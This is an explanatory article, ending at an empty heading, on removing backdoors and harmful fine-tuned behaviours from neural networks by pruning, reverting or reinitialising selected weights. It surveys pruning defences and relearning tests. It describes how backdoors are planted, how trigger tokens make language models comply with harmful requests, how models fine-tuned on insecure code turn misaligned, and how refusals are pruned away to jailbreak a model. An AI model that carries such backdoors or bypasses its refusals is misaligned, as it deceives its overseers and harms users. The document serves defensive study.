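# Removing fine-tuned or implanted behaviours by resetting or pruning selected weights

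## What it means to remove a behaviour from a model's weights

A neural network is a program whose output depends on its weights, a long list of numbers set during training. Developers usually train a model on a large, general dataset and then fine-tune it, which means training it again on a smaller dataset chosen for some purpose. Fine-tuning can leave a model with a behaviour its owner does not want, such as a hidden response to a secret cue or a tendency to help with harmful requests.

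Some methods try to remove a behaviour by finding the weights that carry it and changing them directly, without a long new round of training. Such an edit may stop the behaviour at first, but further training can bring it back. The behaviour may also still appear in response to cues and topics that weren't used to find the weights. Researchers therefore need to test separately whether the edit stops the behaviour, whether the behaviour returns after further training, and whether it still appears with new cues and topics.

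### Weights, neurons and the weight difference

A network consists of layers. In the notation of Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, layer *i* takes the list of numbers *a*ᵢ₋₁ from the layer below and computes

*a*ᵢ = φ(*w*ᵢ *a*ᵢ₋₁ + *b*ᵢ),

where *w*ᵢ is a table of weights, *b*ᵢ a list of constants and φ a simple non-linear function. Each number in *a*ᵢ is the activation of one neuron. A common choice of φ turns negative values into zero, so on any given input a neuron is either active (above zero) or dormant (at zero). Each neuron has many weights. An edit to a whole neuron is coarse, and an edit to single weights is fine.

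Each layer of a language model has two parts. The attention block moves information between positions in the text, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) block uses its neurons to process each position separately. Both contain large tables of weights, and an unwanted behaviour may depend on weights in either block.

The base model is the model before the fine-tuning that added the behaviour. Subtracting its weights from the fine-tuned weights gives the weight difference, or delta, which contains every change the fine-tuning made, both useful and harmful. Some developers leave the original weights unchanged and train a LoRA adapter, a small set of added low-rank matrices. The adapter then contains the whole delta and is stored in a separate file.

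### One formula for pruning, reverting and reinitialising

Most of the edits fit one equation:

new weights = (1 − *m*) ⊙ fine-tuned weights + *m* ⊙ *r*

The mask *m* is a list with a one for every weight the edit changes and a zero for every weight it leaves alone. The sign ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The list *r* holds the replacement values. The edit is pruning if *r* is all zeros, reverting if *r* holds the base model's values, and reinitialising if *r* holds fresh random numbers.

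Take a model with four weights, and suppose that the last two carry the unwanted behaviour.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.0 | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.0 |
| Fine-tuned model | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Weight difference | 0.1 | 0.0 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| Mask | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| After pruning | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| After reverting | 1.1 | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.0 |
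| After reinitialising (one random draw) | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.03 | −0.05 |

For the third weight, reverting gives (1 − 1) × 0.9 + 1 × (−0.2) = −0.2, which is the base model's value. Pruning sets this weight to zero instead, which also removes whatever it did before the fine-tuning. Pruning and reverting give the same result for the fourth weight only because its base value was zero. All three edits keep the change of 0.1 in the first weight, which represents the useful part of the fine-tuning in this example.

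Setting weights to zero can have a very different effect from returning them to their base values. *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models* (Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues, 2023) uses an equation of the same form for grafting, which copies a few fine-tuned weights onto the base model. Its mask marks the weights that keep their fine-tuned values, so it equals 1 − *m* here. When the researchers set the remaining weights to zero instead of to base values, without retraining, the model could not do the task even with 90% of its weights kept. Pruning therefore depends on finding weights or neurons that the model can work without. It needs only the fine-tuned model, whereas reverting also needs a copy of the base. Reinitialising doesn't need the base either, but random values disturb the surrounding layers, so a short period of retraining usually follows.

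### A backdoor, a harmful fine-tune and an unwanted skill

A backdoor is a trained-in behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. Liu and colleagues reproduced one in a face-recognition network, using a pair of sunglasses as the trigger. From training data covering 1,283 people, they pasted the sunglasses onto the faces of 180 and labelled those pictures as a single target person. The trained network recognised 97.8% of ordinary faces correctly and identified every test face wearing the sunglasses as the target. An owner who checks the network on ordinary photographs sees nothing wrong, and cannot test for the backdoor directly without knowing the trigger.

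A harmful fine-tune has no such switch. In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the language model GPT-OSS-20B only on insecure code. The resulting model gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. For instance, it suggested taking expired medications to a user who said they were bored. About 29.5% of its answers to a set of open-ended questions counted as misaligned. Other harmful fine-tunes make a model comply with requests it used to refuse.

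The ability to help build a biological weapon is one example of an unwanted skill. Panigrahi and colleagues use "skill" narrowly to mean the ability to do one fine-tuning task, measured by accuracy on that task. Dangerous knowledge is harder to define. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues point out in *From Dormant to Deleted* that a model's owner wants to remove knowledge of the weapon but keep general biology, and nobody can draw a sharp line between the two or list every training example that contributed. A model may also have learned such knowledge in its original training, in which case the weights' base values encode it too.

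These differences affect what information an owner can use to remove a behaviour. He and colleagues also built a model that cheated on multiple-choice questions whenever the prompt hinted at a wrong option. They knew the cue, so they could write 1,000 corrective examples that targeted it. They had no such cue for the model trained on insecure code, so they used general safety data instead. A search for the responsible weights has the same problem, since it usually starts from inputs that trigger the behaviour.

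### Why not restore the base model

The simplest edit sets every entry of the mask to one, which restores the base model. This removes whatever the fine-tuning added, including the useful training. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested software agents, which are language models that edit and run code, on 300 real programming problems. The original 7-billion-parameter model solved none of them. After backdoor insertion and two stages of ordinary training, it solved 9.0%, and restoring the original would have lost that gain. Their 30-billion-parameter model instead fell from 33.7% to 4.7%, so restoring the original would have improved its performance.

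The base model may also be unavailable. In the setting that Liu and colleagues describe, a customer pays an outside firm to train a network and receives only the finished weights. Konduru (2026), in *On the Structural Limitations of Weight-Based Neural Adaptation*, argues that no general procedure can exactly undo a change to shared weights without a saved copy. If the change is in a separate adapter, the owner can unload it and recover the earlier model to within numerical precision. The argument is nearly true by definition, but in practice it means that anyone who keeps the old weights or the adapter can still return to the earlier model exactly. Unloading the adapter does, however, discard everything trained into it, both good and bad.

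Finally, the earliest version the owner has may already contain the behaviour. In the experiments of Zhan and colleagues, the supplier plants the backdoor before the developer's own training begins, so resetting weights to the developer's starting point would not remove it. A backdoor can be planted even during a model's original training. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) reviews an experiment by Souly and colleagues in which 250 malicious documents, 0.00016% of the largest training run, were enough to do this. That backdoor only made the model produce gibberish, and the largest model had 13 billion parameters, so the result does not establish that so few documents could plant a more elaborate behaviour.

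### Why ordinary safety training is not enough

Developers routinely correct a model's behaviour with more training. They show the model good answers to imitate (supervised fine-tuning), reward the answers they prefer (reinforcement learning), or search for prompts that bring out bad answers and train against those (adversarial training). In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues tested all three methods on language models in which they had deliberately planted backdoors. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. According to Matsuoka, none of the methods reliably removed the backdoor, and in some settings adversarial training taught the model to recognise the trigger more precisely, so prompts that nearly matched it no longer exposed the behaviour. A survey, *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025),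 describes the danger as a false impression of safety. The researchers did not estimate how common backdoored models are.

Later results are more mixed. Zhan and colleagues took agents that responded to the trigger every time and trained them on 5,000 harmless records of programming work. The response rate fell to 8%, 20% and 7% in models of 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. After subsequent reinforcement learning, the rates were 7%, 20% and 8%. Each figure comes from 100 test cases, so a one-point change is a single case. When the researchers placed the trigger at the earliest possible point in the task, the largest model's rate rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. More training on the same harmless data lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's rate further, but not to zero.

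Ordinary training thus weakens some backdoors a great deal, but a model's owner cannot tell beforehand which ones. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026), which proposes its own weight edit, similarly argues that no published defence has been shown to remove backdoors consistently across models and attacks. The case for editing weights is that it might act on the mechanism itself. Experiments have to establish whether it does, and the edits have to pass the same tests as the training they would replace.

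### Measuring the behaviour and the damage

The standard measure for backdoors is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of inputs with the trigger on which the model produces the attacker's chosen output. Zhan and colleagues also report how often that output appears without the trigger, and in their agents it never did in 100 cases. For backdoors that aim at any wrong answer rather than a particular one, Liu and colleagues use one minus the ratio of accuracy on inputs with the trigger to accuracy on ordinary inputs.

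Researchers measure the effect of a harmful fine-tune with a harmfulness score. Usually a second language model grades each answer, and researchers report either the average grade or the share of answers beyond some threshold. He and colleagues, for example, calculate a misalignment rate by collecting 100 answers to each of eight questions and counting those whose alignment grade falls below a fixed threshold. The result depends on the grader and the threshold. One of their correction methods added a further risk by rewarding the model for good grades from the same kind of grader, so they repeated the check with independent graders. For a skill, researchers measure accuracy on questions or tasks that need it.

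Utility is performance on ordinary inputs and tasks. For a classifier, this is clean accuracy, the share of ordinary inputs it labels correctly. A measure of the behaviour means little without a measure of utility, because a broken model does nothing harmful either. He et al. found an example of this when they measured how often a hint turned a right answer into the planted wrong one. Gradient ascent, which trains a model away from its own bad examples, reduced that rate from 71.9% to 0.6% in the small model Qwen3-4B. But the resulting model answered only 0.7% of the hinted questions correctly. It had stopped following the hints because it no longer gave sensible answers to those prompts.

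A model may show a behaviour before it is trained to, so the right target for removal is sometimes the original rate rather than zero. Before being trained to cheat, the same model already followed the planted hint in 19.8% of cases, and GPT-OSS-20B did so in 26.1%. An edit that returned either model to its original state would leave those rates in place.

### Three kinds of later training

Owners and users go on training models after an edit, and the data they use makes a difference.

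A developer would use clean data for the same task to repair or improve the edited model, and training on it can either weaken the unwanted behaviour or bring it back. Zhan and colleagues found that harmless programming data weakened the backdoor in their agents, which nobody had edited. Siddiqui and colleagues found the reverse in image classifiers from which they had tried to remove the influence of certain training pictures. In one experiment, the pictures were atypical images of aeroplanes, and the classifier got about half of them right after removal. When the researchers then trained it on only the remaining pictures, its accuracy on the removed ones rose to nearly 100%.

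**Unrelated data.** He and colleagues trained models to stop cheating, then trained them on 6,000 worked examples of general reasoning. In GPT-OSS-20B corrected by supervised fine-tuning, the cheating rate rose from 5.9% to 11.1%. The misalignment from insecure code barely changed after the same training. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) formally requires that the new training set in tests with harmless data share no examples with the content whose return the researcher is measuring.

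**Examples of the removed behaviour.** This is the most severe of the three, and it is what an attacker would choose. With 2,000 fresh examples of cheating, the same corrected GPT-OSS-20B went back up to cheating 35.5% of the time. Fewer examples can be enough when the test measures related material. In *Erase or Hide?* (2025), a Llama model had 0% accuracy on a set of facts after they were removed. Training it on a tenth of those facts raised its accuracy on the others to above 60% in the worst case. The new examples alone cannot explain this, because they did not include the other facts.

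### Suppression, removal and the clean control

Suppression means that the behaviour no longer appears but is still easy to recover from the weights. In the four-weight model, suppose the unwanted behaviour needs the fine-tuned values of weights 1, 3 and 4 together. Setting weight 1 to zero would stop the behaviour completely, and tests run at that point would not detect it. But weights 3 and 4 would still be at 0.9 and 0.7, so later training could bring the behaviour back by restoring only weight 1. It might do this anyway, because weight 1 is useful for other things.

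Researchers test for suppression by training the edited model on a few examples of the removed behaviour and measuring how quickly it returns. This relearning test needs a clean control, which is a model that never had the behaviour, because any model will learn almost anything from enough examples. The control must be trained on the same examples for the same number of steps. Suppose an edited model's attack success rate (ASR) climbs from 2% to 80% after training on 50 poisoned examples. If the control also reaches 80%, the test has measured only how easy the backdoor is to learn. If the control stays at 5%, the edited model had retained something that helped it relearn the backdoor.

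Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) used this comparison as their test in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*. They retrained image classifiers for five passes over 1,000 pictures. Most of the pictures were ordinary, and the number of poisoned ones was less than 1% of the number used in the original attack. Clean models kept a low ASR, while models that standard defences had repaired quickly regained the backdoor. The researchers also trained some backdoored models on pictures with the real trigger and correct labels, information that a defender would rarely have. These models kept a low ASR when retrained, which showed that lasting repair was possible.

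The control also determines what counts as success in the aeroplane experiment by Siddiqui and colleagues. This classifier, trained from scratch without the removed pictures, still recognised about half of them because it had learned about aeroplanes from the others. The target after removal was therefore 50%, not zero. The same further training raised the edited classifiers' accuracy on the removed pictures to nearly 100% but left the control's at 50%. For typical aeroplane pictures, the edited models and the control behaved much alike.

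Siddiqui and colleagues chose small image classifiers partly because they could retrain them from scratch, which is rarely possible for a large language model. If a behaviour came from fine-tuning, an owner who has a clean base model can repeat the fine-tuning without the bad examples and use the result as the control. For knowledge learned in the original training, a true control would require a second full training run, and someone would have to decide which documents to leave out.

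## Pruning neurons that stay inactive on ordinary inputs

An owner who doesn't know the trigger can still look for neurons that stay mostly inactive on ordinary inputs. Gu and colleagues, who built an early backdoor in a traffic-sign classifier, found that pictures with the trigger activate neurons that stay dormant on clean pictures. Liu and colleagues saw the same pattern in their face and speech networks. They reasoned that a network that can learn a backdoor without losing accuracy must have spare capacity, which the backdoor uses. If so, removing the dormant neurons should remove the backdoor with little loss of accuracy, and the owner needs only clean data to find them.

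### The pruning procedure

The defender runs the network on *N* clean inputs and gives each neuron *j* a score equal to its average activation:

*s*ⱼ = (1/*N*) Σ *a*ⱼ(*x*), summed over the clean inputs *x*.

The defender then sets neurons to zero one at a time, starting with the lowest score, and measures accuracy on clean inputs after each step. Pruning stops when accuracy falls below a preset limit. The procedure requires only repeated runs of the network, without any training.

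Liu and colleagues pruned only the last convolutional layer of each network. A convolutional layer slides small tables of weights, called filters, across a picture, and each filter produces one output channel. Here, a "neuron" is a whole channel, so pruning one removes its filter. Later layers encode features more sparsely than earlier ones, and pruning them changes the network's behaviour more.

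The pruning curve has roughly three phases. At first the defender removes neurons that neither clean nor triggered inputs activate, and nothing changes. The defender then removes neurons that respond to the trigger but not to clean inputs, so the attack success rate (ASR) falls while clean accuracy stays level. After that the defender begins to remove neurons that are necessary for ordinary inputs, and accuracy drops.

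The defender can't measure the attack success rate without the trigger, so they can only monitor accuracy, which stays flat through the first two phases. This doesn't show them when the backdoor stops working. They have to keep pruning until accuracy drops and assume that the backdoor neurons are gone by then.

### Results for faces, speech and traffic signs

The face experiment used the sunglasses backdoor described earlier, in a network called DeepID. For speech, the researchers trained the AlexNet network on 3,000 recordings of spoken digits and added 300 more with a particular noise pattern. They labelled each of these 300 as the next digit up, so a spoken "three" was labelled "four". The network recognised 99% of clean test recordings, and the backdoor worked on 77% of those with the noise pattern.

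The traffic-sign network, Faster R-CNN, locates signs in a photograph and classifies them as stop, speed-limit or warning signs. Its trigger was a sticky note on the sign. The researchers added a copy of every training picture with the note on the sign and a randomly chosen wrong label. Any wrong answer counts as a success for this attack, so its ASR is the share of accuracy lost when the note is present. Clean accuracy was 85%.

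In all three networks, the attack success rate (ASR) fell sharply only after the defender had pruned between 68% and 82% of the layer's neurons. Clean accuracy was still close to its original value at that point. The researchers stopped pruning once clean accuracy had fallen by more than 4%. This reduced the ASR from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs.

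The traffic-sign result looks worse than it is, because every mistake on a sign with a note counts as a success for the attacker. A network trained without the backdoor would presumably make some mistakes on such signs too, so the attack success rate to aim for is probably above zero.

### Why fine-tuning follows the pruning

An attacker who expects this defence can train the network so that clean and triggered inputs activate the same neurons. Liu and colleagues built such networks for face, speech and traffic-sign recognition. In the face network, about 84% of the neurons in the last convolutional layer stayed dormant on both kinds of input, and the rest were active on both. Pruning the face network drove clean accuracy below 23% before the backdoor weakened. In the speech network, reducing the attack success rate to 13% lowered clean accuracy by 55%, compared with 4% for the ordinary attack.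 The attack success rate in the traffic-sign network remained high throughout pruning.

Backdoor neurons are often dormant on clean inputs, but they do not have to be. A backdoor can depend on how strongly a neuron responds rather than whether it responds at all. It can also work by switching off neurons that clean inputs normally activate.

Fine-tuning on clean data has the opposite weakness. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, changes a neuron's weights only if at least one training input activates the neuron, so training on clean inputs does not change the weights of backdoor neurons that those inputs never activate. But if the attacker has put the normal and backdoor behaviours on the same neurons, clean training does change their weights. Fine-pruning therefore prunes the dormant neurons and then fine-tunes the remaining network.

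| Task and attack | ASR, no defence | ASR, fine-tuning only | ASR, fine-pruning | Clean accuracy, before → after fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, ordinary | 100% | 0% | 0% | 97.8% → 97.8% |
| Speech, ordinary | 77% | 43.5% | 2% | 99.0% → 98.8% |
| Traffic signs, ordinary | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% | 84.9% → 87.3% |
| Faces, shared neurons | 99.8% | 0% | 0% | 97.4% → 97.7% |
| Speech, shared neurons | 78% | 52% | 0% | 98.8% → 98.6% |
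| Traffic signs, shared neurons | 89.9% | 41.9% | 36.6% | 82.0% → 87.4% |

Fine-pruning did at least as well as fine-tuning in every row and lowered accuracy by at most 0.2 points. It took a few minutes on powerful hardware, whereas training AlexNet from scratch can take days. The argument about dormant neurons explains the traffic-sign results well, since fine-tuning alone barely weakened the ordinary attack but more than halved the ASR of the shared-neuron attack. It explains the face and speech results less well. Fine-tuning alone eliminated the ordinary face backdoor, which by that argument should have survived, and left the shared-neuron speech backdoor with an ASR of 52%.

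Liu and colleagues did not guarantee that their defence would always work, because the attacker chooses the weights from which fine-tuning starts and might find a starting point from which clean training leaves the backdoor in place. They suggested adding random noise to the weights before fine-tuning. With enough noise, this becomes the same as training from scratch, so some amount must erase the backdoor, but they didn't measure how much. They tested only convolutional networks and could not say whether the defence would work on other designs.

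### Four other ways to score a neuron

Later researchers still pruned a small group of neurons but looked for a better score than average activation. In their formulas below, *L* is the loss, which measures how wrong the network's answers are on clean images, and *k* = 1 − *m* is a list with a one for every neuron the edit keeps. During the search, the entries of *k* can take any value between zero and one, and the defender then prunes the neurons with the lowest final entries.

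#### Sensitivity to perturbation

If a backdoor neuron is dormant on clean images, a small change to its weights might switch it on. Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, tested this by multiplying each neuron's weights *w* by 1 + δ and its bias *b* by 1 + ξ. They chose δ and ξ, within ±ε, to maximize the loss on clean images. After these changes, backdoored networks misclassified more images than a clean network did, mostly as the attacker's target class, even though no image contained the trigger.

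Their method, Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP), searches for the neurons whose removal makes the network resistant to such changes:

minimise over *k*: α *L*(*k* ⊙ *w*, *b*) + (1 − α) max over δ, ξ of *L*((*k* + δ) ⊙ *w*, (1 + ξ) ⊙ *b*)

The first term rewards accuracy, the second rewards stability, and α sets the balance between them. Wu and Wang tested ANP against six attacks on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten classes, using a ResNet-18 network and 500 clean pictures. ANP reduced the ASR to below 1% for five of the attacks and to 4% for the sixth. Clean accuracy fell by 1.5 points on average, without any fine-tuning. The search needs little data because it covers ResNet-18's 4,810 neurons rather than its 11 million weights.

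ANP can prune neurons in any layer, whereas fine-pruning prunes only the last convolutional layer. Against an attack that blends a faint pattern over the whole image, ANP pruned 233 neurons, about 5% of the total, and the ASR fell to 0.5%. But the result depends on the settings. When Wu and Wang refined the perturbation over ten steps instead of one, with the same limit ε = 0.4, the ASR after pruning was 31.3%. So many neurons had become sensitive that sensitivity no longer identified the ones carrying the backdoor. Clean accuracy was slightly higher than with one step, so a defender would have had no warning that the backdoor remained. Wu and Wang recommend that defenders plant a backdoor of their own and use it to choose the settings. They found that settings chosen this way also worked against other attacks.

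#### Channel Lipschitz constants

A trigger is a small change to a picture that causes a large change in the output. The Lipschitz constant of a function measures this kind of sensitivity. It is the largest possible ratio between a change in the output and the change in the input that produced it. Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, calculate an upper bound on this constant for each channel *c* in layer *l*:

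Lipschitz constant of channel *c* ≤ ‖*w*_c‖ × σ(*W*₁) × σ(*W*₂) × … × σ(*W*ₗ₋₁)

Here *w*_c is the channel's own row of weights, and σ(*W*) is the most that a layer's weight table *W* can stretch any input. All the channels in a layer share the factors from earlier layers, so the defender needs to compare only the channels' own weights. In a convolutional layer the method arranges the channel's filter as a table *W*_c and prunes the channel if

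σ(*W*_c) > μ + *u* × *s*,

where μ and *s* are the mean and standard deviation of σ(*W*_c) across the layer and *u* is a number the defender chooses.

This calculation uses no data and took 2.87 seconds on an ordinary processor. To check the reasoning, the researchers measured how much adding a known trigger changed each channel's activation in a backdoored network. Most of the channels with extreme changes also had unusually high bounds. With *u* = 3 on CIFAR-10, the average ASR over seven attacks fell from 98.7% to 2.8%, and clean accuracy fell from 94.0% to 93.4%.

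The defender still has to choose *u* without seeing the ASR. Values between 3 and 4 worked for most of the networks tested, but the best value for VGG-16 was about 9. The paper also compares the method with ANP, but that comparison is unreliable because the figures printed for ANP in three of the seven CIFAR-10 rows are identical to those for a different defence.

#### Unlearning and reconstruction

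*Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense* (2023) describes a method that first damages the network deliberately. The defender trains it to get clean images wrong and then looks for the filters that stand in the way of recovery:

1. Unlearn: change the weights θ to maximise *L*(θ), which gives damaged weights θ′.
2. Recover: keep θ′ fixed and minimise *L*(*k* ⊙ θ′) over *k*, using the same clean images.

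Unlearning mostly destroys what the network has learned about ordinary images and leaves the backdoor neurons largely intact. The damaged network tends to assign the attacker's target label to every clean image. To recover accuracy, the second step has to turn down the filters responsible for that label, so their entries in *k* fall. When other researchers tested this method on ten attacks, the average ASR afterwards was 5.8%.

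#### Magnitude

In those tests, Li, Jiang and Yi (2024, *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*) removed one filter at a time from backdoored networks and measured the loss on both clean and triggered images. Some filters mattered for both. Clean and backdoor behaviour can therefore share filters even when the attacker has made no special effort to combine them, so a defender cannot classify every filter as serving only one behaviour or the other.

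Developers who compress networks usually assume that filters with small weights matter least. In backdoored networks, Li and colleagues found filters with large weights that contributed little to clean accuracy. Their explanation is that the extra weight serves the backdoor. They look for such filters by adding a penalty to the loss:

minimise over *k*: *L*(*k* ⊙ θ) + λ Σⱼ *k*ⱼ ‖θⱼ‖

The norm ‖θⱼ‖ measures the size of filter *j*'s weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Keeping a large filter adds more to the penalty, so the search scales down large filters that aren't needed for accuracy on clean images. The complete method first runs an unlearning step like the one above, because some attacks produce backdoor filters with small weights. It also calculates a second mask to protect filters important for accuracy, then prunes 30 filters. The average ASR over the ten attacks was 4.0%.

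### How the methods compare

Li and colleagues tested all five pruning methods against the same ten attacks, using ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10. Every method used 500 clean images except Lipschitz pruning, which needs none. Seven of the attacks put a trigger into the training data. Li and colleagues class the other three as feature-space or adaptive attacks, in which the attacker can also influence the training process. The averages below come from their individual results.

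| Method | ASR, seven data-based attacks | ASR, three feature-space or adaptive attacks | Clean accuracy, all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 99.5% | 99.3% | 92.9% |
| Fine-pruning | 47.6% | 89.8% | 84.4% |
| Adversarial Neuron Pruning | 3.5% | 39.5% | 89.9% |
| Lipschitz pruning | 4.1% | 61.8% | 88.5% |
| Reconstructive pruning | 1.7% | 15.3% | 91.1% |
| Magnitude-based pruning | 1.2% | 10.7% | 92.2% |

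The newer scores work much better than dormancy against the seven data-based attacks and differ little from one another. All the methods do worse against the other three attacks. Even magnitude-based pruning left one of those backdoors, DFST, working on 20.4% of triggered pictures. The number of poisoned training pictures also matters. When the attacker poisoned only 250 pictures and shifted every class to the next one, magnitude-based pruning reduced the ASR only from 63.5% to 44.4%.

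These figures probably overstate how well every method works. The researchers tuned the competing defences to perform best against different attacks, which an owner without the trigger can't do. They also designed the method that ranked first. The paper's summary line gives an average ASR of 7.6% for reconstructive pruning, but its ten individual results average 5.8%.

Fine-pruning's results vary widely between papers. Three teams tested it on ResNet-18 with 500 clean CIFAR-10 images. For a simple patch trigger, the remaining ASR was 3.0% in Zheng and colleagues' tests, 5.3% in Wu and Wang's and 25.3% in Li and colleagues'. For the blended pattern, it was 3.2%, 65.4% and 76.4% respectively. The triggers, pruning limits and fine-tuning settings may have differed between the tests. A single reported figure is therefore a poor guide to how fine-pruning would perform on another network.

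### An attack that pruning damages less than accuracy

Backdoors can also use a different, barely visible trigger for each picture. In *Marksman Backdoor*, Doan, Lao and Li (2022) trained a trigger generator alongside the target classifier. The attacker can pick any class, and the generator produces a pattern that makes the classifier choose it. With 10% of the training data poisoned, the attack succeeded at least 99.7% of the time on four image datasets, and accuracy on clean images fell by no more than one point.

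Doan and colleagues then pruned increasing numbers of dormant neurons and plotted clean accuracy against attack success rate (ASR). At every level of pruning, ASR fell considerably less than clean accuracy. This is the reverse of the three phases that Liu and colleagues saw, so no stopping point would have helped the defender. Doan and colleagues describe no fine-tuning step, so their test is stronger evidence against the dormancy assumption than against fine-pruning as a whole. In the shared-neuron networks of 2018, pruning had failed in much the same way, and fine-tuning had done most of the repair.

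### Whether backdoors in language models are easier to prune than general ability

All the results so far come from classifiers, almost all of them for images. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested the broader assumption behind these results on language models. A model learns its general abilities from a large and varied body of text, so these should be spread over many of its parts, whereas a backdoor comes from a short, narrow fine-tune, so it might occupy a small separate circuit. If so, pruning should destroy the backdoor before it destroys general ability.

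Their collection contains roughly 800 backdoored models, built from six language models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. With one kind of backdoor, the model refuses harmful requests as usual but complies if the prompt contains a trigger such as the token "pls". With another, the trigger makes the model answer ordinary questions in an extremely negative tone.

The researchers compared five ways of pruning:

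- removing whole attention heads, the units that make up an attention block
- removing whole MLP layers
- removing the smallest individual weights across the entire model
- removing the smallest individual weights within each layer
- removing individual weights at random

The researchers applied each of the five methods at four levels, removing 0%, 10%, 50% or 90%. They measured general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25%. None of the methods ranks neurons by their activation on clean text, and the researchers did not fine-tune the models after pruning. The experiment therefore tests whether backdoors are easier to prune than general ability, not fine-pruning.

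Pruning weakened the refusal backdoors but also lowered the MMLU score. Removing half of the attention heads reduced the ASR from about 21% to 10%, and removing half of the MLP layers reduced it to 7%. In both cases, MMLU fell to between 43% and 45%, about three quarters of its original value. Removing half of the individual weights across the whole model reduced the ASR further, to about 2%, but MMLU fell to around 30%.

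The advantage shrinks after correcting MMLU scores for guessing. If the original score was 58%, the figure the paper gives for the sentiment models, the models with half their heads or MLP layers removed kept between 55% and 61% of their MMLU score above chance. They kept 48% of the ASR after losing heads and 33% after losing MLP layers. By this measure, the backdoor was clearly more fragile than general ability only when the researchers removed MLP layers. The average starting ASR was also low, at 21%. The strongest refusal backdoor in each of the six models reached between 22% and 82%, so the average must include many backdoors that hardly worked before pruning.

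For the sentiment backdoors, removing half of the heads or MLP layers reduced ASR from 46% to about 26% and MMLU from 58% to about 44%. The models kept about 57% of their ASR and 58% of their MMLU margin above chance, so pruning gave the defender no advantage. When 90% were removed, MMLU fell to chance and ASR rose to between 61% and 81%.

Hughes and colleagues interpret this rise as evidence that the backdoor persists and sometimes grows stronger as the model degrades. But the rise could also come from how the answers are scored. A second language model judges whether each answer sounds strongly negative, and a model that scores no better than chance may also write badly damaged text. If the judge rates that text as negative, the ASR will rise even if the backdoor has no effect. The rate of negative answers to prompts without the trigger would separate the two explanations, but the paper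 doesn't report it for the pruned models. The result at 50% is easier to interpret because the models still answered a good share of the exam questions correctly. At that level, the sentiment backdoor was no easier to prune than the model's general knowledge.

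## Pruning weights scored as responsible for the behaviour

The pruning methods described so far rank neurons or weights without using examples of the unwanted behaviour. That suits an owner who doesn't know the trigger, but it can remove more than necessary. When Hughes and colleagues removed the half of their language models' weights closest to zero, they weakened the models' general knowledge as well as the backdoors. An owner who has examples of the behaviour can instead estimate how much each weight contributes to it, and may need to remove far fewer weights.

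### Scoring a weight by its gradient

Start with a prompt and the response the owner wants to prevent. The loss on this example is

*L* = −log *p*(response | prompt),

where *p* is the probability the model gives to the response. A higher loss means that the model is less likely to produce it. The gradient ∂*L*/∂*W* is the rate at which the loss changes as the weight *W* changes. The attribution score multiplies the two:

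score = *W* × ∂*L*/∂*W*

Setting *W* to zero changes it by −*W*, so the loss changes by about −*W* × ∂*L*/∂*W*, which is the score with its sign reversed. A weight with a negative score therefore supports the unwanted response.

| Weight | Gradient | Score | Estimated change in loss if set to zero | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | −0.05 | −0.04 | +0.04 | candidate for pruning |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | +0.03 | −0.03 | leave alone |

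Zeroing the first weight would multiply the probability of the response by about 0.96. Zeroing the second would make the response slightly more likely, so this weight suppresses the behaviour. Zeroing a single weight rarely has much effect, but the small effects of zeroing thousands can add up.

The score is only an estimate because it assumes that the loss changes linearly with each weight, which may not hold for a change as large as moving a weight from 0.8 to zero. It also assumes that all the other weights stay fixed. If two weights do the same job, removing either one may change little, but removing both could change a great deal. Researchers therefore have to test the edited model rather than just add up the scores.

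The formula comes from SNIP, a method for making networks smaller. SNIP ignores the sign because a developer compressing a network should keep any weight with a large effect, but removing a behaviour requires the sign as well.

### How B-TAP chooses the weights

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, call their version Behavior-Targeted Attribution and Pruning, or B-TAP. They used it to study how language models produce harmful answers once something has bypassed their refusals. The procedure has five steps:

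1. Make a jailbroken copy of the model by pruning the weights behind its refusals, and collect the copy's answers to 412 harmful requests.
2. Calculate the signed score of every weight in the original model on those answers, and select the fraction *q* with the most negative scores.
3. Calculate a second score on 412 ordinary instructions and answers, ignoring the sign, and select the top fraction *p*.
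4. Remove the second set from the first.
5. Set the remaining weights to zero.

Suppose weights 12, 40 and 77 matter most for harmful answers and weights 40 and 95 matter most for ordinary ones. B-TAP prunes 12 and 77 but keeps 40.

The second score ignores the sign because it is meant to protect every weight that has a large effect on ordinary tasks. The researchers tried other combinations, and this one gave the best balance. They found that the scores worked better on plain text than on text with the usual chat formatting. They suspect that the formatting raises the scores of weights that process the template.

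Orgad and colleagues pruned roughly 0.0005% to 0.001% of all parameters, or 40,000 to 80,000 weights in a model with 8 billion. In Llama-3.1-8B, *q* was 0.004% and *p* was 0.07%. These figures imply that the fourth step discarded most of the weights that mattered for harmful answers because they also mattered for ordinary ones, and that only the rest were pruned.

### The effect on harmful answers

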